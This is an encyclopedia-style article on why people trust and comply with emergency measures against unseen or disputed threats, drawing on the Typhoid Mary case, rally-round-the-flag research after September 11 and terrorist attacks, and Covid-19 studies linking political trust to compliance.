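# Public trust and compliance with emergency measures against unseen or disputed threats

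## What are trust, consent and compliance?

Emergency measures are temporary rules, such as quarantines, curfews, rationing and travel bans, by which a government restricts ordinary life to meet a sudden danger. People can judge for themselves whether such a rule makes sense when a flood is coming up the street, but they have to rely on what others report when the danger is a virus or a terrorist plot. Political scientists, psychologists and lawyers have studied why people accept such restrictions and why they stop accepting them. Proposals for emergency restrictions on artificial intelligence raise the same question, because few people have experienced the danger those restrictions would address.

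Mary Mallon, an Irish-born cook in New York, carried typhoid bacteria without feeling ill. In 1907 the city's health officials took her by force to an island in the East River. Two years later she complained in a letter to a newspaper editor, reproduced in Tyson's *In Her Own Words*, that the Board of Health kept her a prisoner "without being sick nor needing medical treatment". A new health commissioner released her in 1910 on her promise never to work as a cook again. In 1915 officials traced an outbreak at a Manhattan maternity hospital to its cook, "Mrs. Brown", who was Mallon. They sent her back to the island, where she died in 1938. By Tyson's count, she infected 47 people, three of whom died.

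The promise had required Mallon to give up her trade. The historian Judith Leavitt argues in PBS's *Typhoid Mary* that the city did not retrain her for comparable work and that its officials never convinced her that she endangered anyone. The evidence against her was laboratory cultures and a list of households where people had fallen sick, and she would have had to accept both on the word of the people who had locked her up.

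### The terms

Political trust is the belief that a government or other political institution will act well even when nobody is watching it. *Political trust in the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic* (Devine, Valgarðsson and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable to a person or institution that could do harm. Such trust matters only when the outcome is uncertain. It can also be specific to a task, so a person may trust a health ministry to run hospitals but not to keep medical records private.

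Support is approval of a particular measure, and pollsters usually measure it with a survey question. Political scientists also use the word more broadly. Devine (2024), in *Does Political Trust Matter?*, explains that "political support" ranges from patriotism to the rating of a prime minister, with trust somewhere in between. The narrow sense is more useful for emergency rules, because people can change their minds about a curfew within a week without changing their minds about the state.

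Compliance is following a measure, whatever one thinks of it. Public consent exists when a population as a whole continues to support and comply with a measure enough for it to last without heavy coercion.

Any of these can be present without the others. The political scientist Margaret Levi (2022), in *Trustworthy Government*, recalls Americans who thought their government served them fairly well and backed many of its programmes, but still protested against the war in Vietnam. They trusted the government but did not support this policy. Conversely, someone who thinks ministers are incompetent may approve of a mask rule because a family doctor recommends it. Mallon appears to have stayed away from cooking for more than a year after her release, and so complied with a rule she neither believed in nor approved of.

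People also often fail to follow rules that they are willing to follow. *Adherence to the test, trace, and isolate system in the UK* (Smith, Potts and colleagues, 2021) analysed 37 surveys from the first eleven months of the Covid-19 pandemic. About 70% of people without symptoms said they would stay at home if symptoms developed, but only 42.5% of people who had recently had symptoms reported staying at home for the required ten days. The two figures come from different people, and intending to obey a rule is not quite the same as approving of it, but the reasons people gave for going out suggest that few rejected the rule. The most common reasons were buying groceries or medicine (21.5%) and going to work (15.8%), while 13.2% said they had thought staying at home unnecessary.

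High compliance does not prove that the public consents. If people stay off the streets only while soldiers patrol them, compliance lasts only as long as the government can pay for the patrols.

### Why people obey

The simplest motive for compliance is fear of punishment. People who comply only for this reason should respond to the chance of getting caught rather than to the danger, since the fine is the same whether or not the virus is real. Tom Tyler, a professor of law and psychology at Yale, has long studied the limits of this idea. Tyler and Mentovich (2023) argue in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect* that punishment works where authorities can monitor people, as on an aircraft, where cabin crew and smoke detectors can detect smoking. It works poorly for widespread or hidden behaviour, in which they include everyday mask wearing and social distancing. They add that threats can displace people's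 initial willingness to comply, so that surveillance creates a need for more surveillance.

An unseen danger makes this worse because the authorities often cannot find the people they want to restrict unless those people come forward. In September 2020 England introduced fines of up to £10,000 for failing to self-isolate. Reicher (2021) argues in *Contrasting figures on adherence to self-isolation* that the fines gave poorer people a reason to avoid testing and to withhold their friends' names. When Liverpool offered tests to the whole city that November, residents of the most deprived fifth of areas were half as likely to take one as those in the most affluent fifth. The official evaluation pointed to fears of losing income or a job, so the Liverpool figures are more relevant to lost pay than to fines.

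People also obey because the danger itself frightens them. On this account, compliance should be weak when people can't see the danger, and should rise and fall with the news and with their guesses about their own exposure. The British surveys fit this pattern. Smith and colleagues found that people who suspected that Covid-19 was causing their symptoms were more likely to request a test, and that people who believed they had already had the disease were less likely to isolate. Trust could reduce or increase this fear. Someone who is confident that the authorities have the threat under control may worry less and take fewer precautions, but someone who believes official warnings may worry more. Devine and colleagues pooled studies of the link between trust and perceived risk and found that it averaged about zero.

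Tyler's own explanation is legitimacy, the quality of an authority or law that makes people feel they ought to obey it. Following the sociologist Max Weber, Tyler and Mentovich say it combines a sense of obligation with trust and confidence in the authorities. Legitimacy therefore overlaps with political trust but is not the same, since a person can feel bound by the law while expecting little good from the government. Tyler argues that legitimacy grows out of procedural justice, people's judgment that the authorities use fair procedures. That judgment depends partly on whether officials hear people out and apply rules neutrally when making decisions, and partly on whether they treat individuals with respect and show good motives.

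If Tyler is right, people will obey a rule against a threat they cannot see, as they obey other rules, so long as the procedure behind it seems fair. They may stop obeying when the procedure seems unfair, even if the danger is as great as before. Tyler and Mentovich acknowledge that legitimacy is easiest to sustain for laws against acts that everyone considers wrong. But emergency rules typically forbid things that were harmless the month before, such as having friends to dinner. Smoking bans in public places became easier to justify once people recognised that smoke harmed bystanders. When a threat is unseen, people have to take somebody's word that bystanders are being harmed.

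Levi's theory of contingent consent holds that people are willing to obey if the government seems fair and other citizens are doing their share. She developed it in *Consent, Dissent, and Patriotism* (1997), a study of two centuries of military service policy in six democracies. In both world wars, for example, English-speaking Canadians volunteered in large numbers and French-speaking Canadians hardly at all. Both groups faced the same enemy, but many Francophones thought that the federal government had broken its promises on bilingual education and that the constitutional bargain allowed conscription only if someone invaded Canada. They also expected to receive orders in English, which some of them could not follow.

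Punishment plays a different role in Levi's theory than it does in deterrence. Levi, who began with taxation, remarks in the Berggruen Institute interview *Reports of U.S. Democracy's Death Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* that no ruler can put "a fed under every bed". Rulers therefore need what she calls quasi-voluntary compliance. Penalties for free-riders help secure it by assuring everyone else that they are not paying alone. The same reasoning explains why a black market in rationed goods can do damage beyond the goods it diverts.

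If consent is contingent, visible rule-breaking should weigh heavily with people who cannot observe the threat, because they can still observe their neighbours and leaders. A minister's breach should weigh most. When the required behaviour is private, as with home isolation, people have to guess what others are doing, and a pessimistic guess may be enough to make them unwilling to comply. By this standard, Mallon had grounds for complaint, because New York knew of other carriers who disobeyed its rules and left many of them at liberty while it held her.

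All four motives concern whether people want to comply, but some people who want to comply cannot afford to. Britain offered a £500 grant to people who had to isolate, but according to Reicher, only about one in eight workers was eligible and only about 30% of applicants received it. A cleaner who goes to work with a cough under such a scheme may still trust the government, support the rule and fear the disease.

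### Unseen and disputed threats

An unseen threat is a danger that most people know only from reports, because they can't observe it or its victims. A disputed threat is one whose existence or size people publicly contest. Unseen threats are often disputed, because a claim that nobody can check first-hand is easier to deny, but a threat can be one without the other. New Yorkers in 1907 couldn't see who carried typhoid, but the city's elite gave weight to the medical case against Mallon. Everyone in a valley can see a drought and still disagree about how long it will last. The Canadian case involved neither kind of doubt, since Francophones knew there was a war and contested their duty to fight in it.

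The difference matters because, according to Devine and colleagues, people use trust as a heuristic, or mental shortcut: those who cannot assess a policy themselves take their cue from an institution or politician they trust. Trust in any prominent source should therefore increase compliance when all of them warn of the same unseen danger, but when they disagree, trust in a source that disputes the danger can reduce compliance.

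Some people learn of a danger from their own experience or from someone they know. This can mislead them, as it may have misled those who thought a past infection excused them from isolating. Officials reach nearly everyone, but not always effectively. Only about half of respondents in the British surveys could identify the main symptoms of Covid-19, though the government had publicised them for months. People who ignore officials may still listen to experts, and Tyler and Mentovich cite evidence that trust in science can sustain obedience when trust in the law is low. Party leaders supply elite cues, which are signals from prominent people that others use to form their own views. Levi reports that Republicans who hesitated over Covid-19 vaccines tended to respond well when Republican leaders endorsed the vaccines and to become more resistant when Democrats did.

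The news media carry most of these messages and add their own judgment. Most New Yorkers knew of Mary Mallon largely through newspapers, one of which printed a drawing of her breaking skulls into a skillet. Local messengers can matter as much as the message. Levi describes research by the political scientist Prerna Singh on smallpox vaccination, which people in both China and India distrusted as a colonial import. China used messengers and messages suited to its culture and effectively ended the disease. India did not succeed until the 1970s, when local religious leaders joined the effort. The two countries differed in many other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the messengers.

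### What each measurement counts

Trust and support are states of mind that researchers usually measure with surveys, but the answers can be ambiguous. Levi warns that answers to a general question about trust in government may reflect a liking for the politicians in office or irritation with the tax authority. She prefers to study what people do.

Another problem with surveys about compliance is that people dislike admitting to a breach. Daoust, Bélanger and colleagues (2021), in *A guilt-free strategy increases self-reported non-compliance with COVID-19 preventive measures*, tested this in twelve countries. Half of their respondents answered a yes-or-no question about activities such as having a group of friends over. The other half first read that some people had changed their habits while others had not or could not, and were also given the answer options "occasionally" and "only when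 necessary". The gentler version raised admitted non-compliance by 9 to 16 percentage points, depending on the activity. The extra answer options might account for part of the rise. But in a parallel Canadian survey, the gentler wording added about 10 points for behaviour that broke official guidance and about 3 for behaviour that did not, which suggests that embarrassment explains most of the rise. Earlier experiments in Denmark and Germany, using a different technique, had not detected this under-reporting.

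Direct observation can reveal much larger gaps. In *Self-reported vs Directly Observed Face Mask Use in Kenya*, people reported going without a mask on 12% of their outings, while observers in public places saw no mask on 90% of the people they counted. Self-reports can also understate mask use. *A systematic review of observational methods used to quantify personal protective behaviours* includes a Bangkok hospital where 86% of patients said they wore face coverings and observers saw all of them doing so.

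Estimates of compliance also depend on whom a survey reaches. In early 2021 Britain's statistics office reported that 86% to 90% of people were fully self-isolating. The surveys that Smith and colleagues analysed had put the figure at 52% weeks earlier. Reicher attributes most of the difference to the samples. The statistics office interviewed people already known to the national Test and Trace system, who had taken a test or been named as a contact. Only 19% of those it approached took part. The other surveys sampled the general population, in which most people with symptoms never requested a test.

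Phone-location data avoid the problem of false answers because they track the movement of devices. They can show that journeys fell by half after an order to stay at home, but not why, since a phone that stays in one place looks the same whether its owner is obedient, frightened or out of work. They also do not record whether people wore masks or who came to dinner, and they leave out anyone who does not carry a phone.

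Enforcement records, such as fines and arrests, cover only the breaches that officials detected and chose to pursue. Fines may rise because more people broke the rules or because more police were looking. Similarly, New York's long confinement of Mallon is better evidence of the health department's choices than of how many carriers were handling food.

No single instrument measures public consent, so researchers have to infer it from several of these sources over time. The best evidence is often what people continue to do after enforcement weakens.

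## Do people rally behind the government, and for how long?

Governments often gain public support in the first weeks of a crisis, when they are also writing their emergency rules. Political scientists call this a rally-round-the-flag effect, or rally effect. Approval of a leader or trust in institutions may rise, but neither is the same as support for a particular measure. A popular government can nevertheless introduce restrictions that people would have resisted a month earlier, and it may still be enforcing them after its popularity has gone.

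The American political scientist John Mueller introduced the term in 1970, in a study of presidential popularity from Harry Truman to Lyndon Johnson. He expected a rally when an event met three conditions. It had to be international, because a crisis at home is more likely to divide people. It had to directly involve the United States, and especially the president. And it had to be specific, dramatic and sharply focused, so that the public would pay attention.

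Unseen threats often don't meet the last condition. An epidemic builds up over weeks, and a terrorist plot that the police have stopped leaves little for the public to see. If Mueller was right, a government that warns of a danger should get a smaller rally than one that has just suffered an attack.

### Why support rises

One explanation is that danger makes people anxious and draws them closer to their own group. They look to its leaders for protection, or take comfort in believing somebody competent is in charge. *'Rally round the flag'* (Kritzinger and colleagues, 2021) argues that such a rally should depend on how threatened people feel, however well or badly the government responds, and should include people who vote for the opposition. It should fade as people feel safer.

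The other explanation, from research described in *The Constituent Foundations of the Rally-Round-the-Flag Phenomenon* (Baum, 2002), is that rallies result from a pause in criticism and do not require a surge of patriotism. Early in a foreign crisis, the administration has most of the information, opposition politicians hesitate to attack it, and journalists have few critics to quote. People who usually hear both praise and blame hear mostly praise, and their opinion of the president improves. If this explanation is right, the rally should end when the critics return, even if the danger is as great as before, and there should be no rally where the opposition never stops criticising.

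The two are hard to tell apart in practice. Opposition politicians may keep quiet because their voters are frightened, and speak up again once those voters calm down.

The size of a rally also depends on how many people are available to join it. Baum points out that a president's committed supporters already approve of him, while his committed opponents can always find reasons to keep disapproving. The people who change their minds are mostly mild disapprovers, many of whom belong to the other party or to none. Baum asks why Franklin Roosevelt's approval rose by only 12 percentage points after Pearl Harbor, while George W. Bush's rose by 35 after September 11, 2001. Part of the answer might be that Roosevelt was already popular and had few people left to win over, whereas Bush's approval was at 51% before the attacks.

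### George W. Bush after September 11

The polling company Gallup has asked Americans since the 1930s whether they approve of how the president is handling his job. *Bush Job Approval Highest in Gallup History* (Moore, 2001) lists George W. Bush's ratings up to the second week after the September 11 attacks, and Gallup's *Despite Recent Lows Bush Approval Average Midrange* covers them almost to the end of his presidency.

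| Date | Approval | Recent events |
|---|---|---|
| Early February 2001 | 57% | Bush takes office in January |
| 7–10 September 2001 | 51% | None of note |
| 14–15 September 2001 | 86% | Attacks on New York and Washington |
| 21–22 September 2001 | 90% | Bush's address to Congress |
| 20–22 September 2002 | 66% | First anniversary of the attacks |
| March 2003 | 58%, then 71% | Invasion of Iraq |
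| December 2003 | 56%, then 63% | Capture of Saddam Hussein |
| September 2005 | 40% | Hurricane Katrina and mounting difficulties in Iraq |
| Autumn 2008 | 25% | Bank bailout |

In the first week disapproval fell from 39% to 10%, and the share with no opinion fell from 10% to 4%. Gallup interviewed different people each time, but the totals imply that most of the new approvers had disapproved of Bush a few days earlier, as Baum's argument would predict. Approval then rose four points to 90%, little more than the margin of error, after a televised speech that 74% of Americans said they had watched live. Support for military action was 88% in the September poll before the speech and 89% in the one after, so the speech can't have created it.

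The rally lasted unusually long. According to Gallup's *Bush Approval Ratings One Year After the Peak* (2002), Bush's approval rating stayed within five points of its high for 16 weeks, whereas earlier presidents had typically lost that much in one to four. It then fell by about six points every three months. His father's rally was more typical. His father's approval reached 89% at the end of the Gulf War in 1991, and Gallup had it at 77% six weeks later. A year after the victory it was 41%.

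When George W. Bush's rally ended depends on what one takes as his normal approval rating. The Los Angeles Times' *Bush Falls to Pre-9/11 Approval Rating* put the end just over two years after the attacks, when his approval slipped to 50%. The article cites the Republican pollster Bill McInturff, who found that every earlier president with such a boost had lost it within 46 weeks. But the article's baseline was 51%, the lowest rating Bush had received before the attacks. Gallup's 21 polls from before the attacks average about 56%. By that standard, nearly all of the rally had gone after eighteen months, when his approval was 58% on the eve of the Iraq war. The invasion then started a second, smaller rally.

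The steady decline in the first year looks more like slowly fading anxiety than a sudden return of criticism, but Gallup's approval question measured neither. The clearest sign of the opposition's influence came in early 2004, when approval dropped from 60% to 49%. Gallup connects the drop with the Democratic primaries, which gave the president's critics months of news coverage. Although Bush's approval had once reached 90%, it averaged 62% in his first term and 37% in his second.

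### Is September 11 typical?

Much of what people believe about rallies comes from this one case. *How Terrorism Does (and Does Not) Affect Citizens' Political Attitudes* (Godefroidt, 2022) tested how far it generalises with a meta-analysis, which statistically combined the results of 326 studies. The studies were conducted between 1985 and 2020 and had more than 400,000 respondents in about 30 countries. Godefroidt converted each result into a correlation, a number that is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when they rise and fall together perfectly.

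The average correlation between terrorism and rallying behind the government was 0.090, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation in people's answers. Terrorism was somewhat more strongly correlated with hostility to outsiders (0.126) and conservative views (0.131), but all three correlations are small.

Even this average depends a good deal on American studies, which gave a rally correlation of 0.155, compared with 0.004 in Israeli studies (indistinguishable from zero) and 0.053 in studies from everywhere else. Studies that referred to September 11 averaged 0.224, and the others 0.061. The results were particularly strong when researchers asked about Bush, and Godefroidt suggests that much of the supposed rally round the flag was support for him in particular. The rally studies also showed some signs of publication bias, which can arise when rallies are easier to publish than null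 results, so the true average may be even lower.

Many of these studies could not show that terrorism caused the attitudes they measured. Nearly half surveyed people only once and compared, for instance, those who worried about terrorism with those who did not. People who already admire the president may also take the president's warnings more seriously, so worry and approval could be correlated even without a rally.

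An interrupted survey, in which an unexpected event happens partway through the interviews, avoids this problem. For example, when a bomb explodes halfway through a national survey on trust, the answers given before the explosion show what trust looked like without the attack. If the people who answer afterwards are otherwise similar, the difference between the two groups is an estimate of the attack's effect.

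The method rests on two assumptions. First, chance must largely determine who answers before the event and who answers after it. This fails if interviewers reach pensioners in the first week and people with long working hours in the last. Second, nothing else that affects trust can change at the same time. A government scandal in the same week would spoil the comparison, and so would a rise in trust that began a month earlier. Researchers can check for such problems by comparing the age, income and education of the two groups, by looking for trends before the event, and by testing whether answers changed on a question that the event should not have affected.

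Nägel, Nivette and Czymara (2024), in *Do jihadist terrorist attacks cause changes in institutional trust?*, used the method on eight attacks. They looked for every jihadist attack that killed at least one civilian in a country while the European Social Survey, a large face-to-face survey held every two years, was being conducted there. France, Israel and Russia each had two such attacks, and Germany and the Netherlands had one each. Respondents rated their trust in the police, the legal system, parliament and politicians from 0 to 10.

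The results varied greatly between attacks. After the attack on the satirical magazine *Charlie Hebdo* in Paris in January 2015, trust rose in every institution except the legal system. The murder of the film-maker Theo van Gogh in Amsterdam in 2004 raised trust only in parliament. After the bombing of a Moscow airport in January 2011, Russians trusted the police and the legal system less than before. Nägel and colleagues mention reports that corruption in the security services may have made the bombing easier, so Russians may have had a reason to blame the authorities rather than rally behind them.

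When Nägel and colleagues pooled the eight attacks, they found no statistically significant effect on trust in any of the four institutions or on the average across them. The result closest to significance was a gain of 0.14 points in trust in parliament. The size of the effects did not depend on whether they counted interviews from the first two weeks after an attack or from the first five.

Godefroidt found a significant average effect, while Nägel and colleagues did not. The main reason is probably that the studies covered different events. Godefroidt's data included September 11, but the European Social Survey began only after the attacks. The studies also measured different outcomes. Godefroidt counted approval of leaders and attachment to the nation as rallying, along with political trust. Nägel and colleagues counted only trust in institutions, including the police, whom people may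 blame for failing to prevent an attack.

The remaining disagreement is small. Godefroidt's figure for countries other than the United States and Israel, 0.053, corresponds to a difference of about a tenth of a standard deviation between people interviewed before and after an attack. A study of eight attacks with effects in opposite directions could easily miss a difference of that size. The European result therefore suggests that a government cannot count on a rally, but it does not prove that rallies never happen. The European sample also left out some of the continent's deadliest attacks, including those in Paris in November 2015 and in Nice in 2016, because they did not coincide with the survey.

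### Did lockdowns or infections raise trust in 2020?

In the spring of 2020, researchers recorded rising support for governments in Canada, the Netherlands, Sweden and elsewhere. This happened even though the Covid-19 pandemic was not a sharply focused event and its economic damage might have been expected to turn people against their governments. But Kritzinger and colleagues note that support fell in the United States, and that the leaders of Brazil and Japan became less popular.

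Researchers soon disagreed about the cause. Bol and colleagues, whose work Kritzinger and colleagues summarise, studied 15 Western European countries and found that lockdowns had raised trust in government, satisfaction with democracy and, to a lesser extent, the intention to vote for the party of the prime minister or president. They found no such effect from the number of infections during the few weeks their survey covered. They concluded that people were rewarding governments for acting, and that the increase was therefore not strictly a rally effect.

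Schraff (2021), in *Political trust during the Covid-19 pandemic*, came to the opposite conclusion from a Dutch household survey conducted throughout March 2020. Trust was higher after the lockdown than before, but it had already been rising. Once Schraff allowed for this trend, rising infections still had an effect on trust but the lockdown did not. The usual predictors of trust, such as people's views of the economy, also became less informative as the virus spread. Schraff attributes this to anxiety, arguing that it leads people to cling to existing institutions without weighing up how well they perform.

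Interrupted surveys are poorly suited to studying lockdowns because a lockdown breaks the second assumption. Governments imposed lockdowns because infections were rising, so people who answered after the announcement had also seen worse figures on the news. The announcement itself may also have alarmed them. *From rally to reality* (Zoch and Wamsler, 2024) reviews later studies, which have not entirely settled whether lockdowns themselves raised trust. One compared the Dutch lockdown announcement with a different baseline and found that the announcement raised trust substantially. Another followed a group of Dutch people over time and found that fear of infection mattered more than the restrictions.

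Sweden relied largely on recommendations and never ordered its population to stay at home. Trust rose there too, so a full lockdown was not necessary for a rally. On balance, the evidence suggests that trust rose mainly because people feared the virus, and partly because they saw their governments taking action.

If the public rewards decisive action, a government that acts early against a threat few people can see should gain trust. But if people rally only when reported casualties are climbing, that government may have to impose its restrictions without the extra support.

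But fear alone does not seem to have been enough to make people rally behind the government. Kritzinger and colleagues compared Austria and France, which went into lockdown within a day of each other in March 2020. All the parties in the Austrian parliament announced support for the lockdown, while left-wing members of the French lower house voted against the emergency law or abstained. In both countries, the same people answered similar online survey questions every week or two until the summer. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust in the Austrian government rose from just under 0.5 in January to 0.7 in late March. Trust in the French government rose only slightly, from about 0.3.

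The French rated the health consequences of the epidemic as more serious than Austrians did, so if fear were enough to produce a rally, France should have had the larger one. Within Austria, however, the people who saw the greatest risk to health trusted the government most, whichever party they had voted for. Fear may therefore raise trust only when the opposition is not giving people reasons to withhold it.

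Two countries are not enough to establish this. The French government was already less popular, and the epidemic put French hospitals under greater strain. In late March and early April, about 60% of French respondents thought the government's measures did not go far enough.

### How trust fell

The Austrian rally began to shrink almost at once. Trust in the government declined steadily from late March until the surveys ended in July, fastest among opposition voters. People lost trust as they became less worried about their compatriots' health, as the anxiety explanation predicts. They also lost trust as they came to see the measures as too extreme. Containing the virus may have contributed to both changes, since infections fell quickly and the same rules then applied to a smaller danger.

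In England the rally had disappeared by the autumn of 2020. Boehm, Boadu and colleagues (2023), in *Public trust in the Government to control the spread of COVID-19*, asked a panel of smartphone users the same question in eight rounds between October 2020 and December 2021. In every round, most respondents had little or no trust in the government to control the virus. The researchers attribute the early loss of trust partly to the news that the prime minister's chief adviser, Dominic Cummings, had broken the lockdown rules. Fewer than half of the original 1,899 people completed all eight rounds, and Conservative voters were probably under-represented, so the true level of trust may have been somewhat higher.

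The changes in trust between rounds are more informative than its level. Trust was lowest, at 28%, around New Year 2021. Infections were at their highest, scientists were urging stricter rules than ministers would accept, and the government had just withdrawn its promise to relax the rules for Christmas. By the second half of March, trust had risen to 44%. A third national lockdown had begun, the vaccination programme was going well, and cases were low. Trust declined again from July, when the government lifted the remaining legal restrictions although cases were rising. By the last round, there were also reports of parties in Downing Street during earlier lockdowns.

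Trust rose with case numbers in the Netherlands in March 2020, but in England nine months later it was lowest when cases peaked. People may at first have seen the virus as an attack from outside, and later treated case numbers as evidence of how well the government was performing. Part of the contrast comes from the survey question, because people asked whether the government can control the virus will naturally consider whether it is doing so.

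In England, support for the measures was also much higher than trust in the government. In January 2021, only about three in ten people trusted the government to control the virus, but polls found that 85% supported the new lockdown and 77% thought it had come too late. Boehm and colleagues found low trust among people who thought the measures went too far, and even lower trust among those who thought they did not go far enough. Much of the distrust in England therefore came from people who wanted stricter rules.

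The German rally lasted longer. Zoch and Wamsler used a long-running national study that asked adults about their trust in nine institutions, including the government, the courts, the police and the media, both before and during the pandemic. They could therefore track the same 6,501 people, whereas most earlier studies had compared different samples or started too late. On a scale from 1 to 4, average trust rose from 2.37 before the pandemic to 2.55 in the 2020/21 interviews. Most people who changed their answer moved from "little trust" to "pretty much trust". The gain held steady from September 2020 until January 2021 and was still visible, though slightly smaller, from February, almost a year after the first lockdown.

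By the following winter the rise in trust had disappeared, and average trust was about 0.09 points below its level before the pandemic, allowing for the effects of age. Zoch and Wamsler suggest that the restrictions explain part of the fall, but their evidence for this is weak. The fall became smaller and less certain when they took account of infections and restrictions in each respondent's district, but no individual restriction had a statistically significant link with trust that winter. Disappointment that the pandemic was still going on after two years of rules could have produced the same pattern in every district, however strict its restrictions were.

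The average also combines institutions that fared differently. The federal government and parliament gained the most trust in the first year and lost the most in the second, but they still ended it with more trust than they had started with. Trust in the police did not rise during the rally, and in the second year it fell below its old level. The University of Oldenburg's *How the Covid-19 pandemic has affected political trust* (2025), which reports on a continuation of the same study, suggests that some people had turned against the police for enforcing the curfews, contact limits and bans on assembly that politicians had imposed.

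Italy's rally was shorter but also centred on politicians. A panel study cited by Zoch and Wamsler found that Italians' trust in parliament and political parties rose strongly and soon fell back, while their trust in non-partisan institutions did not rise.

The German researchers interviewed their panel again in 2023, when the emergency was over. Trust in the police and in newspapers had still not returned to its pre-pandemic level, but trust in television had. Trust in social media, which Germans had trusted least of all before the pandemic, was higher than at the start.

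## Does trust make people comply?

Governments worry about losing trust partly because they expect people who trust them to follow their rules. The Covid-19 pandemic let researchers test this expectation on a large scale, since nearly every government asked people to make sacrifices against a virus they could not see. Most studies found that people with more political trust complied more. The difference was usually small, though, and trust may not have caused all of it.

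### Trust as a shortcut

People who cannot judge a danger for themselves tend to follow those they trust, so trust can raise or lower compliance depending on what the trusted person says. Devine and colleagues argue that this reliance on trust should matter most when people know little and a policy is demanding. People don't need to trust a government to accept a rule that requires no sacrifice and has an obvious benefit.

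Devine describes similar reasoning in research on taxes, where people use trust to judge whether a sacrifice they make now for a common good will benefit them later. A restaurant owner who closes for a month is in much the same position. The lost income is certain, but the benefit is infections that never happen, and the owner has to trust the government that closing will prevent them.

### How much difference does trust make?

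Devine and colleagues tested these ideas with a meta-analysis of research from roughly the first year and a half of the pandemic. They combined 426 estimates from 67 studies, with nearly 1.5 million observations. Political trust had an average correlation of 0.11 with compliance and 0.10 with vaccination attitudes and uptake. It was more strongly correlated with belief in conspiracy theories about the virus (−0.23), which more trusting people were less likely to hold.

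A correlation of 0.11 is small. In a group of 2,000 people where half trust the government and half comply with a rule, it would mean that 555 of the 1,000 people who trust the government comply (55.5%), compared with 445 of the 1,000 others (44.5%). Guessing who complied from trust alone would be right 55.5% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.19, so the gap between the two halves could be anywhere from 3 to 19 percentage points. Even a small gap can matter in an epidemic, because each person who complies may protect several others. But gaining more trust would help a government only to a limited extent. If trust caused the whole difference in the example, and the distrustful half came to trust the government, compliance across the population would rise from 50% to 55.5%.

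Correlations of this size are normal for political trust. In Devine's wider meta-analysis of 61 studies, which also covered voting and policy preferences, the average was 0.08 across all outcomes and 0.13 for those related to Covid-19.

The correlation between trust and compliance varied widely by region. In North America it was 0.34, which in the same example would mean that 67% of the trusting half complied, compared with 33% of the others. It was 0.15 in Europe and close to zero everywhere else. Devine and colleagues could not tell whether the reason was culture, the politicisation of health advice or simply the smaller number of studies outside Europe and North America. They found no suitable studies from Africa, but *Distrustful Complacency and the COVID‐19 Vaccine* cites research on the 2014 Ebola epidemic in Liberia, which found that people with little trust in their government complied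 less with its health policies.

It also mattered whom people trusted. Trust in the government correlated with compliance at 0.12 but with vaccination at only 0.07. Trust in public health authorities, such as a health department, correlated with vaccination at 0.18 but with compliance at only 0.06, which was not statistically significant. One possible reason is that people see vaccine safety as a medical question, while a stay-at-home order also makes them ask whether the rules are fair and whether anyone will replace their lost wages.

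The United States provides the clearest evidence that trust can reduce compliance. Americans who trusted other institutions generally complied more and were more willing to accept a vaccine. Those who trusted President Donald Trump complied less, were less willing to accept a vaccine, and were more likely to believe conspiracy theories. The shortcut theory predicts this pattern for a leader who played down the danger, but party loyalty could also produce it. Devine's wider meta-analysis found that it made little difference which institution people trusted, but it compared only the size of the correlations, not their direction, so it could not have detected a reversal like the one for Trump.

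A later review, *Political trust and health compliance during a health crisis* (2026), suggests that the link is less dependable than the average implies. It examined 151 studies covering 62 countries, and in 63 of the studies (42%) the relationship between trust and compliance was non-significant, mixed or negative.

This is compatible with a small positive average. When the true correlation is 0.11, a survey of 300 people will fail to detect it about half the time, so some studies should find nothing. But small samples cannot explain most of the disagreement. Devine and colleagues calculated that at least 96% of the variation between their estimates reflected real differences rather than chance. According to the 2026 review, likely sources of these differences include whom people trusted, what they had to do and when, whether the law required it, and how researchers measured trust and compliance.

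### Does trust come first?

Complying with a rule may make people trust the government more. A family that has spent six weeks indoors may prefer to believe that ministers had good reasons for the rule. Trust can also rise because a policy works. *Trust as a catalyst* describes a cycle in which trust helps a government manage a pandemic and good management then raises trust. Something else may also cause both trust and compliance. For example, people who like to follow rules may also tend to think well of those who make them.

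Devine and colleagues say they cannot rule out reverse causation, though they doubt it explains the whole correlation. Few studies of political trust are designed to show the direction of causation. In Devine's wider collection, 77% of the data came from purely correlational research, 17% from studies that followed the same people over time, and 6% from experiments.

Another weakness is that almost all the pandemic data was self-reported. If everyone exaggerated their compliance equally, the correlation would hardly change. But people who trust the government may be more embarrassed to admit breaking its rules, which would make trust look more effective than it is. Careless or forgetful answers would make trust look less effective, because random errors weaken a correlation.

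### What phones recorded

Bargain and Aminjonov (2020), in *Trust and Compliance to Public Health Policies in Times of COVID-19*, reduced both problems by comparing old survey answers with phone-location data. They measured trust using answers about politicians from the 2016 round of the European Social Survey, which behaviour in 2020 cannot have affected. They measured compliance using Google's records of how often people visited different kinds of places, compared with January and early February 2020. Their data covered 233 regions in 19 countries.

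Until early March, movement changed in almost the same way in high-trust and low-trust regions. In mid-March, as governments announced lockdowns, visits to shops and places of recreation fell by about 35 points on average, on a scale where normal activity is 100. The drop was about 5 points, or 14% to 16%, larger in high-trust regions than in low-trust ones. Bargain and Aminjonov compared changes in movement, so a region's usual level of activity cannot explain the gap.

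The gap grew as the rules became stricter. There was no gap in trips to grocery shops and pharmacies, which most lockdowns allowed. This suggests that people in high-trust regions were following the rules and were not simply more afraid of infection, since fear would have reduced those trips too.

However, Bargain and Aminjonov's study compared regions, so it cannot show that the trusting people within each region were the ones who stayed at home. They accounted for unemployment and population density, but high-trust regions may also have had more people who could work from home. Their estimate of lives saved is much less certain. In May 2020 they calculated that a moderate increase in trust, of one standard deviation, would have meant about 4,400 fewer deaths in Europe by mid-April. In a later summary of the revised study, they put the figure at about 10,000.

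Aghajanian, Caeiro and colleagues (2023), in *‘Ask not what your country can do for you’*, found the opposite pattern in similar European data. They studied regions where the financial crisis of 2007–08 had damaged trust. They used the size of each region's construction sector to estimate how badly the crisis had hit it, and from this they predicted how much mistrust had grown. In 2020, people in regions with a larger predicted rise in mistrust reduced their movement more than people elsewhere, especially under strict rules.

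In places where the crisis had made people more mistrustful of one another, they also made fewer trips to grocery shops, pharmacies and parks, even though the law largely allowed these trips. Aghajanian and colleagues conclude that people who doubted the state would protect them were protecting themselves, although they could not observe motives directly in their data.

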